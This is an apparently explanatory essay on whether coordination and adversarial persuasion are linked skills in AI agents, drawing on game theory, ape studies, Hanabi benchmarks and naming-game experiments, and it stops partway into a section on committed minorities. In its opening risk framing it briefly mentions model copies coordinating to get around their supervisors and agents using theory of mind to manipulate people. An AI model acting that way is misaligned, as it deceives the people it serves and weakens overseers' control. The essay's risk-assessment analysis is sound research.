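# Do cooperative coordination and adversarial persuasion come apart as skills in AI agents?

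## The two skills, and what would show that they come apart

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, usually with a large language model choosing each step. Such agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents, and researchers test how well they do so. Some tests reward an agent for succeeding together with a partner. In the card game Hanabi, for instance, players score only as a team and can help one another only through limited hints. Other tests reward an agent for persuading or misleading someone who resists, as in a debate on a contested policy or a party game in which a few players hide which side they are on. Both kinds of test seem to draw on theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent knows, believes or wants. For example, a good teammate and a good liar both work out what the other person has failed to notice.

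Only testing can show whether models that do well on coordination also do well on persuasion, and the answer matters to people who assess the risks of AI systems. Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 on coordination and 30 on persuasion, while model B scores 30 and 90. Both average 60, but a company about to let a model talk to millions of customers needs the persuasion score, and someone who worries that copies of a model might work together to get around their supervisors needs the coordination score. If the two skills are closely correlated, either test can stand in for the other and the average loses little information. Otherwise, a model that looks safe on one test can still be dangerous because of the skill the other test measures.

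*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties, one of them social cognition. Under social skills, it lists cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion as separate abilities, and notes that deception and persuasion could count as harmful depending on the context. However, its scoring protocol gives each system one overall score per faculty, which can hide differences between these abilities. Under the simplest method mentioned, the score aggregates the results of all tasks in the faculty, so excellent cooperation and excellent deception both raise it. Burnell and colleagues also suggest more sophisticated statistical models. They classify what a system can accomplish and stay neutral on how it does so. They separate the four abilities by definition and offer no data on whether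 they vary independently.

### Three kinds of game

We can define the two skills clearly using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. In the tables below, Ana picks a row, Ben picks a column, and each cell gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's.

In a common-payoff game the players share one score. Ana and Ben want to meet, cannot reach each other by phone, and must each pick a place:

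| | Ben: station | Ben: café |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: café** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Coordination skill is the ability to reach a good joint outcome with a partner who gains from the same outcome. Two people who want to meet, and have two equally good places to do it, have no conflict of interest but can still fail by choosing different places. One way to solve this is a convention, an arbitrary shared practice that works because everyone follows it, such as always meeting at the station.

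Because coordination relies on conventions, it also matters a lot who an agent plays with. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, which may have picked up the same private habits in training. In cross-play, it plays with separately trained or otherwise different partners, who lack those habits. Ad hoc teamwork goes further by pairing the agent with partners it has never met or trained with. An agent that does very well in self-play but fails in cross-play has learned conventions that only its copies share, so a high self-play score is weak evidence of coordination skill.

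In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Ana hides a coin in one hand and Ben guesses which:

| | Ben: guesses left | Ben: guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: hides left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Ana: hides right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Ana can play at random or try deception, which means giving another agent a false belief in order to gain from it. If she glances nervously at her empty hand and this convinces Ben that it isn't empty, she has deceived him without speaking.

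Most of life lies between these extremes, in mixed-motive games, where interests partly overlap. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Ben: cooperates | Ben: defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana: defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each. But whatever Ben does, Ana earns more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if he defects), and the same is true for Ben.

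Adversarial persuasion means changing the belief or choice of someone who starts opposed or whose interests conflict with the persuader's. Persuasion is not inherently zero-sum. A nurse who talks a frightened patient into a vaccination overcomes real resistance, and both benefit. Burnell and colleagues define persuasion as the ability to influence others' attitudes, beliefs or behaviors, which doesn't require a conflict of interest. In a strictly zero-sum game between two careful players, talk has no effect. Ben does best to ignore whatever Ana tells him about the coin because he knows she gains only when he guesses wrong. Persuasion needs a listener who has some reason to listen or who misjudges the speaker. Persuasion experiments differ in what the persuader must overcome. In some it is only a prior opinion, in others an opposed payoff, and success against one may not carry over to the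 other.

Hidden-role games combine several of these situations. The majority side is honest and must find its opponents, while the minority side is concealed and must escape detection. Teammates share a payoff, and the game between the two teams is zero-sum. The majority side wins by pooling what its members know and convincing the doubters among them, while the minority side wins mostly by lying. An overall win rate therefore mixes coordination, persuasion and deception, so separate win rates for each side are far more informative.

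The prisoner's dilemma also involves a cooperative disposition, which is the willingness to choose the jointly better action when a selfish one has a higher payoff. This disposition is a tendency rather than a skill. A model that defects in every round may understand the payoff table perfectly. Two agents that are both eager to help can still fail to meet because one waits at the station and the other at the café. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. They leave these tendencies, which they call propensities, out of their taxonomy, although they consider them critical for deployment decisions.

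### Three hypotheses

There are three broad views of how coordination and persuasion relate. The shared-competence hypothesis is that a single ability drives both. Theory of mind is the obvious candidate, because an agent has to model what the other party already thinks in order to give a useful hint or plant a false belief. The separate-skills hypothesis is that this resemblance is superficial. Choosing a hint that a partner will read correctly may have little in common in practice with keeping a false story consistent under questioning, and a model could learn either skill without the other. The shared-core hypothesis is that both skills rely on a common base, such as tracking beliefs, but each also requires abilities of its own. Coordination might require adapting to a partner's conventions, for example, and persuasion might require picking the argument that will sway a particular opponent.

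Each makes different predictions:

| | Shared competence | Separate skills | Shared core, separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation across models, at equal general capability** | High, close to 1 after correction for noise | Near 0 | Positive but clearly below 1 |
| **Double dissociation** | None beyond chance | Common | Possible, mostly among models that already have the core |
| **Effect of training one skill** | The other improves about as much | The other stays where it was | The other improves in part |

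A dissociation is a case in which one skill is strong and the other is weak. A single dissociation, such as a model that coordinates well but persuades badly, is weak evidence that the skills are separate, because the persuasion test may just be harder. If one ability drove performance on both tests, and passing took 40 units of it for coordination and 70 for persuasion, a model with 55 units would pass the coordination test and fail the persuasion test.

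A double dissociation, in which some agents are better at coordination and others at persuasion, is much stronger evidence than a pattern in one direction. If both scores rose with a single ability, the model with more of it would lead on both tests, so a true crossing, where each model leads on one test, rules out that explanation. But crossings can also arise by chance. If two models have exactly equal ability and the tests have independent random errors, the models will cross half the time. Ten models make 45 pairs, and almost any pair of noisy tests will produce a few crossings among them, so a crossing counts as evidence only if it recurs when the tests are repeated.

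Training experiments give the most direct evidence, because the experimenter deliberately changes one skill instead of relying on existing differences among models. But a model trained on coordination games may also have become better at planning or following instructions, and either would raise its persuasion score even if coordination and persuasion shared no social skill. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model with the same amount of training on a non-social task. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned tricks for one game rather than a coordination skill that could transfer.

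### How correlations mislead

The two skills can be correlated only if their scores are comparable, and often they are not. Coordination tests tend to be scored in points, while competitive games often use an Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses against other players. In the usual version, a player with a rating lead over an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)), so a player rated 200 points higher is expected to take about 76% of the available game points. After each game, the rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a fixed number of points, often between 10 and 40. An Elo rating is therefore relative to the field. If every model in a league became much better at lying by the same amount, the ratings would not change. This is a serious gap for a risk assessor, because the danger to the public depends on how well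 the models lie rather than on which of them lies best.

Points and Elo ratings have no common unit, so researchers often compare how the two measures rank the models. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on coordination and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on persuasion. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

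A correlation of 0.8 looks like good evidence for a shared competence, and it may be nothing of the kind. General capability, meaning overall reasoning and language ability, can raise both skills and so make them look like one. A standard remedy is the partial correlation. For each model one predicts the coordination score and the persuasion score from its general capability, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains. With C for coordination, P for persuasion and G for general capability, the formula is:

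partial r = (r_CP − r_CG × r_PG) / √((1 − r_CG²) × (1 − r_PG²))

Suppose each skill correlates 0.8 with general capability. If the two skills correlate 0.64 with each other, the raw correlation looks strong, but the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0 and general capability accounts for the whole association. If the skills correlate 0.8 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44, a substantial link that general capability does not explain.

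Noise has the opposite effect and makes one skill look like two. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between test-takers, and researchers usually estimate it by giving the same test twice. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially if the task is complex and has several steps. Most social games are tasks of this kind. Reliability also varies in tests of primates. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that different sessions of a test battery for tamarins, a small monkey, agreed rather poorly, while chimpanzees that repeated 13 tasks after two years kept broadly stable scores.

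Measurement error lowers the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.9 shows up as 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Taken at face value, 0.54 suggests that the skills are only loosely related, when they are in fact very closely related. Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 recovers the true correlation, but this requires knowing the reliabilities. If they were both 0.8, the same 0.54 would point to a true correlation of about 0.68.

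Noise and general capability together can make the partial correlation misleading. In the earlier example where it was 0, the two social tests each correlated 0.8 with general capability and 0.64 with each other. If both tests are perfectly reliable, each skill varies considerably in ways that neither general capability nor the other skill accounts for, so the separate-skills hypothesis looks right. But if both tests measure only general capability, each with a reliability of 0.64, they would also correlate 0.8 with a perfect measure of general capability and 0.64 with each other. In that case there is only one competence, and the rest of the variation in scores is noise. Because the correlations are the same in both cases, we need the tests' reliabilities to distinguish them.

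An imperfect measure of general capability causes a different error. If the two social tests are perfectly reliable but the capability measure has a reliability of 0.6, its correlation with each skill drops from 0.8 to about 0.62. Adjusting for capability then removes too little of the correlation between the two skills. A true partial correlation of 0 appears as roughly 0.42, and an analyst would wrongly report that the skills share a social core.

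Correlations across a handful of models can make a hypothesis more or less plausible, but they will rarely settle the question alone. SocialGym, one of the few suites built for this kind of comparison, tests the same ten models on 22 social games. With ten models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.14 to 0.87, which is compatible with all three hypotheses. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although models from one company share data and training methods.

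### Motive mistaken for skill

Another source of error is testing the two skills with different tasks, a problem that psychologists who study apes have argued over for two decades. Schmelz and Call, in *The psychology of primate cooperation and competition*, describe the research agendas on the two subjects as misaligned, which makes results hard to compare across them. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, avoided this problem by using the same two tasks in both cooperative and competitive settings. Across four experiments, the chimpanzees did better at both tasks when competing.

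The task that drew the most attention was object choice, in which an ape has to find food hidden in one of several closed containers. Chimpanzees failed to find the food when a helpful human pointed at the right container. The same chimpanzees knew where to look when a human rival reached for it unsuccessfully, even though the two gestures looked much alike. This looks like a dissociation, because chimpanzees seem able to reason about a competitor's goals but not a helper's.

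Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, made the case stronger. Their experimenters first behaved either generously, by letting the ape take food, or meanly, by pulling it away. Then the generous one pointed to the cup that hid a piece of banana, and the mean one held a palm out toward it and told the ape not to take it. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos chose correctly 56% of the time after the helpful gesture, which is not reliably better than the 50% of pure guessing, and 69% of the time after the prohibition. Children aged 24 months showed the reverse and did better with the helpful gesture. Put apes and two-year-olds side by side and the result has the form of a double dissociation. (Children of 18 months resembled the apes, which already sits awkwardly with a simple contrast between species.)

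Schubiger and colleagues, taking up an earlier critique of the 2004 experiment, point out that its competitive version differed in more than the human's motive. The apes had to open a transparent panel before they could choose, and they lost more if they chose wrong. Both features may have made them pay closer attention to the human's cue. The apes could therefore have scored differently in the two conditions even if they understood the cue equally well in both.

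In a later experiment with 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos, MacLean and Hare (2015, *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*) got the opposite result. A human laid out two pieces of banana in plain view and pointed to one. For half the apes, this was the piece they could have. For the other half, it was forbidden, and they had to take the other piece. The apes chose correctly in 69% of trials with the helpful gesture and in 42% with the prohibitive one, which is worse than guessing. Where the researchers could follow the apes' gaze on camera, about 90% of first looks went to the piece under the pointing hand, whatever the gesture meant. An ape that tends to go wherever an arm points would produce this pattern without understanding the human's motive. It would also have scored well in the prohibitive condition of the 2006 experiment, where the prohibited cup was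 the correct choice. Which condition looks easier therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and this makes the original contrast between competitive and cooperative skill look much less secure.

The most recent evidence challenges the claim that apes lack the cooperative skill. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) hid tools in one of two boxes and gave each of nine chimpanzees a key that would open only one. When the human called the animal's name, made food grunts and pointed, the chimpanzees chose the right box in 73% of trials. They did so in 53% of trials when the human pointed silently, and in 46% when the human used grunts and gaze but didn't point. Melis and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee looking for food mostly ignores others unless they might be rivals. That would explain why chimpanzees did better in earlier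 competitive tasks without any difference in skill, and they argue that the field may have mistaken a lack of attention for a lack of competence. The sample was small and the experiment had no competitive condition, so it cannot show that the gap between cooperative and competitive tasks disappears once attention is equal. But it does make the earlier failures to follow helpful pointing weak evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability.

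A language model's equivalent of motive is whatever its training and instructions incline it to attempt. A model that refuses to lie will score badly on a deception test even if it could lie well, and a model may reason at greater length when it faces a rival than when it helps a partner. Either would look like a dissociation between the skills. Differences in attention can instead make separate skills look linked. Schubiger and colleagues caution that correlations across tasks can come from a confound, and a model that keeps garbling the required answer format will do badly at both coordination and persuasion. A sound comparison would keep the inference problem the same and change only who benefits from the answer. It would also count refusals separately from failed attempts and give every model explicit permission and a reason to try.

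## Hanabi: cooperation through limited hints

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share a single score. No player gains by misleading another, so the partner's motive, which made the ape experiments hard to interpret, is the same in every game. The game is difficult because players hold their cards facing outward and see every hand except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, up to a maximum of 25. A player has three options each turn:

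- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player chooses a teammate and a colour or number, and points out every card in that teammate's hand that matches.
- Discard a card, which recovers one token.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, loses its third life, or finishes one last round after the deck runs out. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

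In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to tell everyone the colour and number of every card they need to play. Good players make up for this by inferring more from a hint than its literal content.

### One hint, worked through

Bard and colleagues describe a position from a four-player game in which three of the players, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, take their turns in that order. The team has not played any red or blue cards, and the yellow stack has reached 2. Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which is now useless. Cleo holds a blue 1, which the team also needs. On her turn, Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is red.

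From the literal hint, Ben learns that this card is red and his other cards are not. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so before he looks at anyone else's hand, the chance that he can play the card is 3 in 10. But Ben can also ask why Ana chose this hint. Tokens are scarce, and she could have told Cleo about the blue 1. Since she told Ben about a red card instead, he can probably play it right away. There is no red stack on the table, so a playable red card has to be a 1. But the obvious hint would have been that the card is a 1, so perhaps Ben holds another 1 that Ana doesn't want him to play.

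Both players need theory of mind for this. Ben has to work out what Ana can see, what she wants and which other hints she chose not to give. Ana has to predict that he will do this, because she wastes a token if he takes the hint literally. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

A more advanced move, called the finesse, uses a false belief. In the same position, Ana could tell Cleo that she holds a 2. The card is a red 2, which can't be played yet, but Cleo will probably mistake it for the white 2, which the team needs next. Ben can see Cleo's card and realises that she is about to misplay it. Since Ana wouldn't want that, he concludes that he must hold the red 1, probably as his newest card, and plays it. Cleo can then play her red 2 successfully, so the team plays two cards for one token. Ana had to predict Cleo's false belief and plan around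 it, as a liar does, although here Cleo shares the gain. The finesse is a good reason to expect at least some overlap between coordination and deception.

### Specialists that fail with strangers

A program can score very well in Hanabi without such reasoning. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, uses a trick from logic puzzles about hats. In outline, the player giving the hint works out the best action for each of the other four players, numbers it from 0 to 7 (play or discard one of four cards), adds up the four numbers and divides by 8. The choice of hint signals the remainder, from which each of the four can work out their own action. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6, which add up to 14 and leave a remainder of 6. The player whose number is 5 sees the other three hands, works out that their numbers are 3, 0 and 6, and subtracts these from the remainder to get −3, which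 becomes 5 after adding 8. WTFWThat, a program with a more elaborate code of this kind, averaged 24.89 points in five-player games and got a perfect score in 91.5% of them. It never has to infer why a partner gave a hint, but its code only works if every player uses it.

Other researchers trained agents in self-play using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and gradually favours those that lead to higher scores. The best two-player agent that Bard and colleagues report averaged 23.92 points. They then paired agents from separate training runs. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but their own copy. SmartBot, a hand-written program, crashed when paired with one kind of learning agent, because that agent made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible.

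*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens. The five colours have identical roles in Hanabi, so the rules give no reason to prefer blue to green for any particular message. During self-play, an agent and its copy can happen to develop a private meaning for blue, and training reinforces it because it helps them score. A separate training run develops a different meaning. In one pair of agents from separate runs, one used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

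A simpler game illustrates the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play learn to pull the same 1-point lever, because they can score more with it than with the tenth. But strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine, so if they each pick one at random, their expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. They do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out without talking first.

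Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes private meanings useless. In every training game it shuffles the colours separately for each player, so that one player's blue may be the other's green. They applied it to SAD, then the strongest learning agent for Hanabi, both alone and with an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable. For each version they trained 12 agents:

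| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show the ninefold difference in how well the agents work with others.

Shuffling the colours still leaves room for some private conventions. One agent might use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", while another uses it to mean "discard your first card". Both conventions survive the shuffle and could score equally well, but they fail when the two agents play together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play is not optimal because it does not consistently choose between equally good but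 incompatible strategies. A tie-breaking rule would solve the problem in theory, but the rule would itself be an arbitrary agreement, which strangers don't have.

A Hanabi agent can score well with similar agents but poorly with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training.

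### What the specialists prove about persuasion

These agents show a single dissociation, since they can coordinate, at least with the right partner, but cannot persuade. They can only produce moves in the game, so they cannot make an argument, and they have never had an opponent.

Hanabi agents can coordinate without being able to persuade, but this tells us very little about language models. These agents can't persuade because they lack language. A chess engine can't persuade anyone either, and nobody takes this as evidence that planning and persuasion are unrelated in people. A language model learns its vocabulary, its reasoning and whatever theory of mind it has from largely the same text, so its coordination and persuasion could improve together even if a narrow program can have one skill alone. The evidence that Hanabi agents coordinate well is also weaker than SAD's self-play score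 of 23.97 suggests, and the other-play agent that scored 15.75 with people is a better example.

Specialist agents are more informative about how agents acquire the two skills. Bard and colleagues point out that in two-player zero-sum games such as chess or poker, different equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.) An agent that finds one through self-play is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because two strategies that each do very well with a copy of themselves can be worthless together. Self-play can therefore produce an agent that competes very well but cooperates badly with unfamiliar partners. We can't assume the same contrast holds for persuasion, because a persuader has to know how the listener will react, and copies of the persuader may be just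 as misleading about that as they are about a teammate's conventions.

### Seventeen language models

General-purpose language models can explain a hint in words, and their training text probably includes advice on Hanabi, though they were not built to play it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of these models in teams of two to five. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model, and each model played ten games at each team size. Teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had scored.

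The researchers gave the models different amounts of help in three set-ups:

- **Watson** provides the current state of the game, the other players' cards, and what each player knows directly from hints.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and numbers each card could still have, which the game software works out from past hints. It also includes strategic advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities step by step.
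- **Mycroft** takes away the software's deductions. The model has to keep its own notes on what every player knows and gets them back on its next turn.

For example, if a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5 and receives a red hint, the Watson prompt records that the second card is red. The Sherlock prompt also records that the first card is not red. In Mycroft, the model has to infer and remember this itself.

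The largest difference was between types of model. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, generally scored above 13 points even in Watson, while the others stayed below 10. In Sherlock, the best reasoning models averaged between 15 and 18. Grok-3-mini led with three players (18.0) and four (17.4), and o3 was half a point ahead of it with two. Extra help did not benefit everyone:

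| Model | Change from Watson to Sherlock | Change from Sherlock to Mycroft |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gain | −1.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | About +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.9 | −3.7 |
| o4-mini | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 family (non-reasoning) | −2.4 | Not tested |
| Grok-3 (non-reasoning) | −3.9 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (non-reasoning) | −4.1 | Not tested |

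The non-reasoning models often got confused when prompted to calculate probabilities, and ran out of lives earlier. For the reasoning models, which part of the Sherlock prompt helped is less clear. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson and 16.1 with Sherlock. With a prompt from SPIN-Bench, another test suite, it scored 14.5 when the prompt listed the possible cards and 15.4 when it didn't. Ten games are too few to show that the lists lower scores, but the results suggest that the advice and the instruction to calculate may matter more than the lists.

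The Mycroft results show how much a Hanabi score depends on keeping track of the game. Grok-3-mini and o4-mini were about 2 points apart in Sherlock, but 3.6 apart in Mycroft, where they had to take their own notes and scored 14.9 and 11.3 respectively. When o4-mini compared both models' notes with the true state of several five-player games, it gave Grok-3-mini an overall rating of 0.46 and itself 0.25. Ramesh and colleagues consider both ratings poor. Although o4-mini does badly at the task it was judging, it had the correct answers and did not favour its own notes.

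This seriously complicates a comparison with persuasion. A player that forgets that its third card can't be red will let its partner down because of poor memory, not because it misunderstands its partner. Some errors were even more basic. One model played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2 and explained that this would add three points, although the prompt stated that cards must be played in order. Such errors, like a garbled answer format, could lower both coordination and persuasion scores and make the two skills look linked.

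The scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in the two-player games of Ramesh and colleagues, while SPIN-Bench had reported 6 for the same model and number of players. So one Hanabi score is a noisy measure of a model's coordination skill.

Even the best language models scored below specialist agents and experienced human players. Self-play agents that search through possible moves score above 23. R3D2, a specialist that can play with different team sizes, scores at least 20 in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. Experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23. The best models ranked at about the 25th percentile of 80,699 human results that Ramesh and colleagues collected from BoardGameGeek, a website for board game enthusiasts. People who record their games there are probably keener than most, so the models might rank higher against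 typical players. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Language models did have one clear advantage over the early specialists in that their scores did not collapse when they played with a different partner. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini into teams of o4-mini players in the Mycroft set-up. The mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play results, and in five-player games a single stronger player added about 1.7 points. This is probably because both models use the same human conventions, such as treating a hint as an invitation to play the card, instead of inventing private ones. But one pair of models is weak support for the paper's broader claim that mixed-team performance rises smoothly with capability.

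### Theory of mind and general capability

Ramesh and colleagues warn that an agent that models other people's beliefs well could also use this ability to manipulate them. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) express a similar worry in *LLM-HANABI*. This concern assumes that theory of mind is central to both cooperation and manipulation. Neither team tested persuasion, but Liang and colleagues tried to measure how closely theory of mind correlates with success in Hanabi.

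Fourteen models each played 30 to 50 five-player games. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how its partner would interpret the hint, and the partner wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model compared these statements. The first-order score measures how well the partner's interpretation matched the reason for the hint, and the second-order score measures how well the prediction matched the interpretation. In the earlier example, Ben's first-order score would be high if he realised that Ana wanted him to play the red card, and Ana's second-order score would be high if she had expected him to realise it.

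Across the models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation. Fourteen models are too few to support this conclusion. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

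The first-order score is also an imperfect measure of theory of mind. Every player in a team was a copy of the same model, so a hint and its interpretation can match because both players have the same habits. A model that gives every hint for the same simple reason, and assumes that its partner does too, would score highly without considering what any player knows.

General capability could explain much of the correlation, and Liang and colleagues did not control for it. A measure of general capability that correlated 0.87 with both scores would account for all of the 0.76 correlation between them. If it correlated 0.7 with both, a partial correlation of about 0.53 would remain.

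In the published averages, larger Llama 3.1 models did better on both the game and the first-order score, as one would expect if general capability drove both. But in a recalculation from those averages, adjusting for whether each model is a reasoning model left a correlation of about 0.75, so that difference explains almost none of the link. This is a crude control, because some non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4.1, are highly capable. A fair test would need each model's results on a broad set of non-social tasks.

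Theory of mind, at least as Liang and colleagues measure it, is clearly not enough for good play. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, understood hints about equally well by this measure, with first-order scores of 81.7 and 82.3 out of 100. But Llama averaged 1.8 of the game's 25 points, while Qwen averaged 5.7.

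## Forming shared conventions: naming games and reference games

Most Hanabi agents learn their conventions before the game, from self-play or human text. Other tests measure whether agents can form a new convention while they play. In a naming game, a whole population has to settle on one of several equally good names. In a reference game, one partner repeatedly describes the same few objects to the other, and both can save effort by settling on short descriptions.

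### How a population settles on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with 24 agents, all copies of one language model, and ten letters that could serve as names. Each interaction has four steps:

1. The computer picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the ten letters in random order and a record of its last five interactions. It picks a letter without knowing its partner's choice.
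3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the result to its record, and the oldest entry drops out.

The prompt describes only a two-player game, so nothing rewards agreement across the population, but agreement still emerges. Early on, most pairs fail to match because agents use many different letters. But if a few more agents happen to use F than J, those who use F match more often. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama-3.1-70B kept their letter after 99.4% of first-round successes and changed it after 97.3% of first-round failures. Agents that use the more common letter therefore tend to keep it while the others switch, and it spreads until everyone uses it. All four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested reached consensus, three of them by about the fifteenth round. With Llama-3-70B, even populations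 of 200 agents reached it.

A group of agents can consistently settle on the same letter even when no single agent starts out preferring it. With an empty record and a choice between Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance, but M won all 40 runs. The bias comes from how the model reacts to its record. After playing M and then Q and failing both times, it picked M 84.8% of the time. When it had played Q and then M instead, it picked Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, the agents therefore lean slightly towards M, and each success with M strengthens the lean.

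A shared preference makes the game much easier. In the lever game described earlier, strangers had no way to agree on one of nine identical levers. Copies of a model can solve this kind of problem without negotiation if they all break ties the same way. Researchers have mostly run the naming game as a form of self-play, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave populations of different models to future work. They also found that agents often tried to undermine their partner's score, sometimes to their own detriment, although the two players always receive the same payoff. So a population can reach consensus even when some members mistake the game for a contest.

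*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measures how much a shared preference for certain names matters by comparing 12 small open-weight models with the classical naming game, a simulation whose agents have no favourite names. Each classical agent keeps a list of the names it has heard. If the listener already knows the name the speaker uses, both delete every other name from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds the new name. The classical agents take a median of 2,076 interactions to reach consensus.

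The language models formed conventions far faster than the classical simulation. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as formed once 95% of the last 50 interactions matched, so the minimum was 50 interactions, which six models achieved. In the five of these with detailed records, the first 20 interactions all matched on the first name in the list, which all agents had seen in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma-2 needed 250 instead of 130. The fastest model was still 28 times as fast as the classical simulation, while Qwen2.5-7B was about twice as fast and converged in only two of three runs.

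The slowdown shows that the agents do negotiate when they can't rely on list order. But they still settled on the same name from run to run, which suggests that they share a preference for a particular letter and that much of their speed comes from being copies of the same model.

Two models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, never formed a convention in the standard set-up, but this isn't good evidence that they lack the skill, because changing the prompt could change whether a model converged. Llama-3.1-8B converged every time once the prompt told its agents to be self-interested. Phi-3-mini normally converged in 90% of runs, but it never did when the prompt presented the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence, although the table added no information.

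Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that agents earned points for a mismatch, and reports that conventions still formed. Bin Tareaf treats this as a sign that the finding is robust, but it looks more like a failure of coordination skill, since agents that keep matching when a match loses them points are following a habit instead of pursuing the joint outcome.

### How a stubborn minority overturns a convention

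Once all the language models in a population use the same name, they usually keep using it. To test how stable this convention is, researchers add a committed minority, a group of agents that always use a different name whatever their results.

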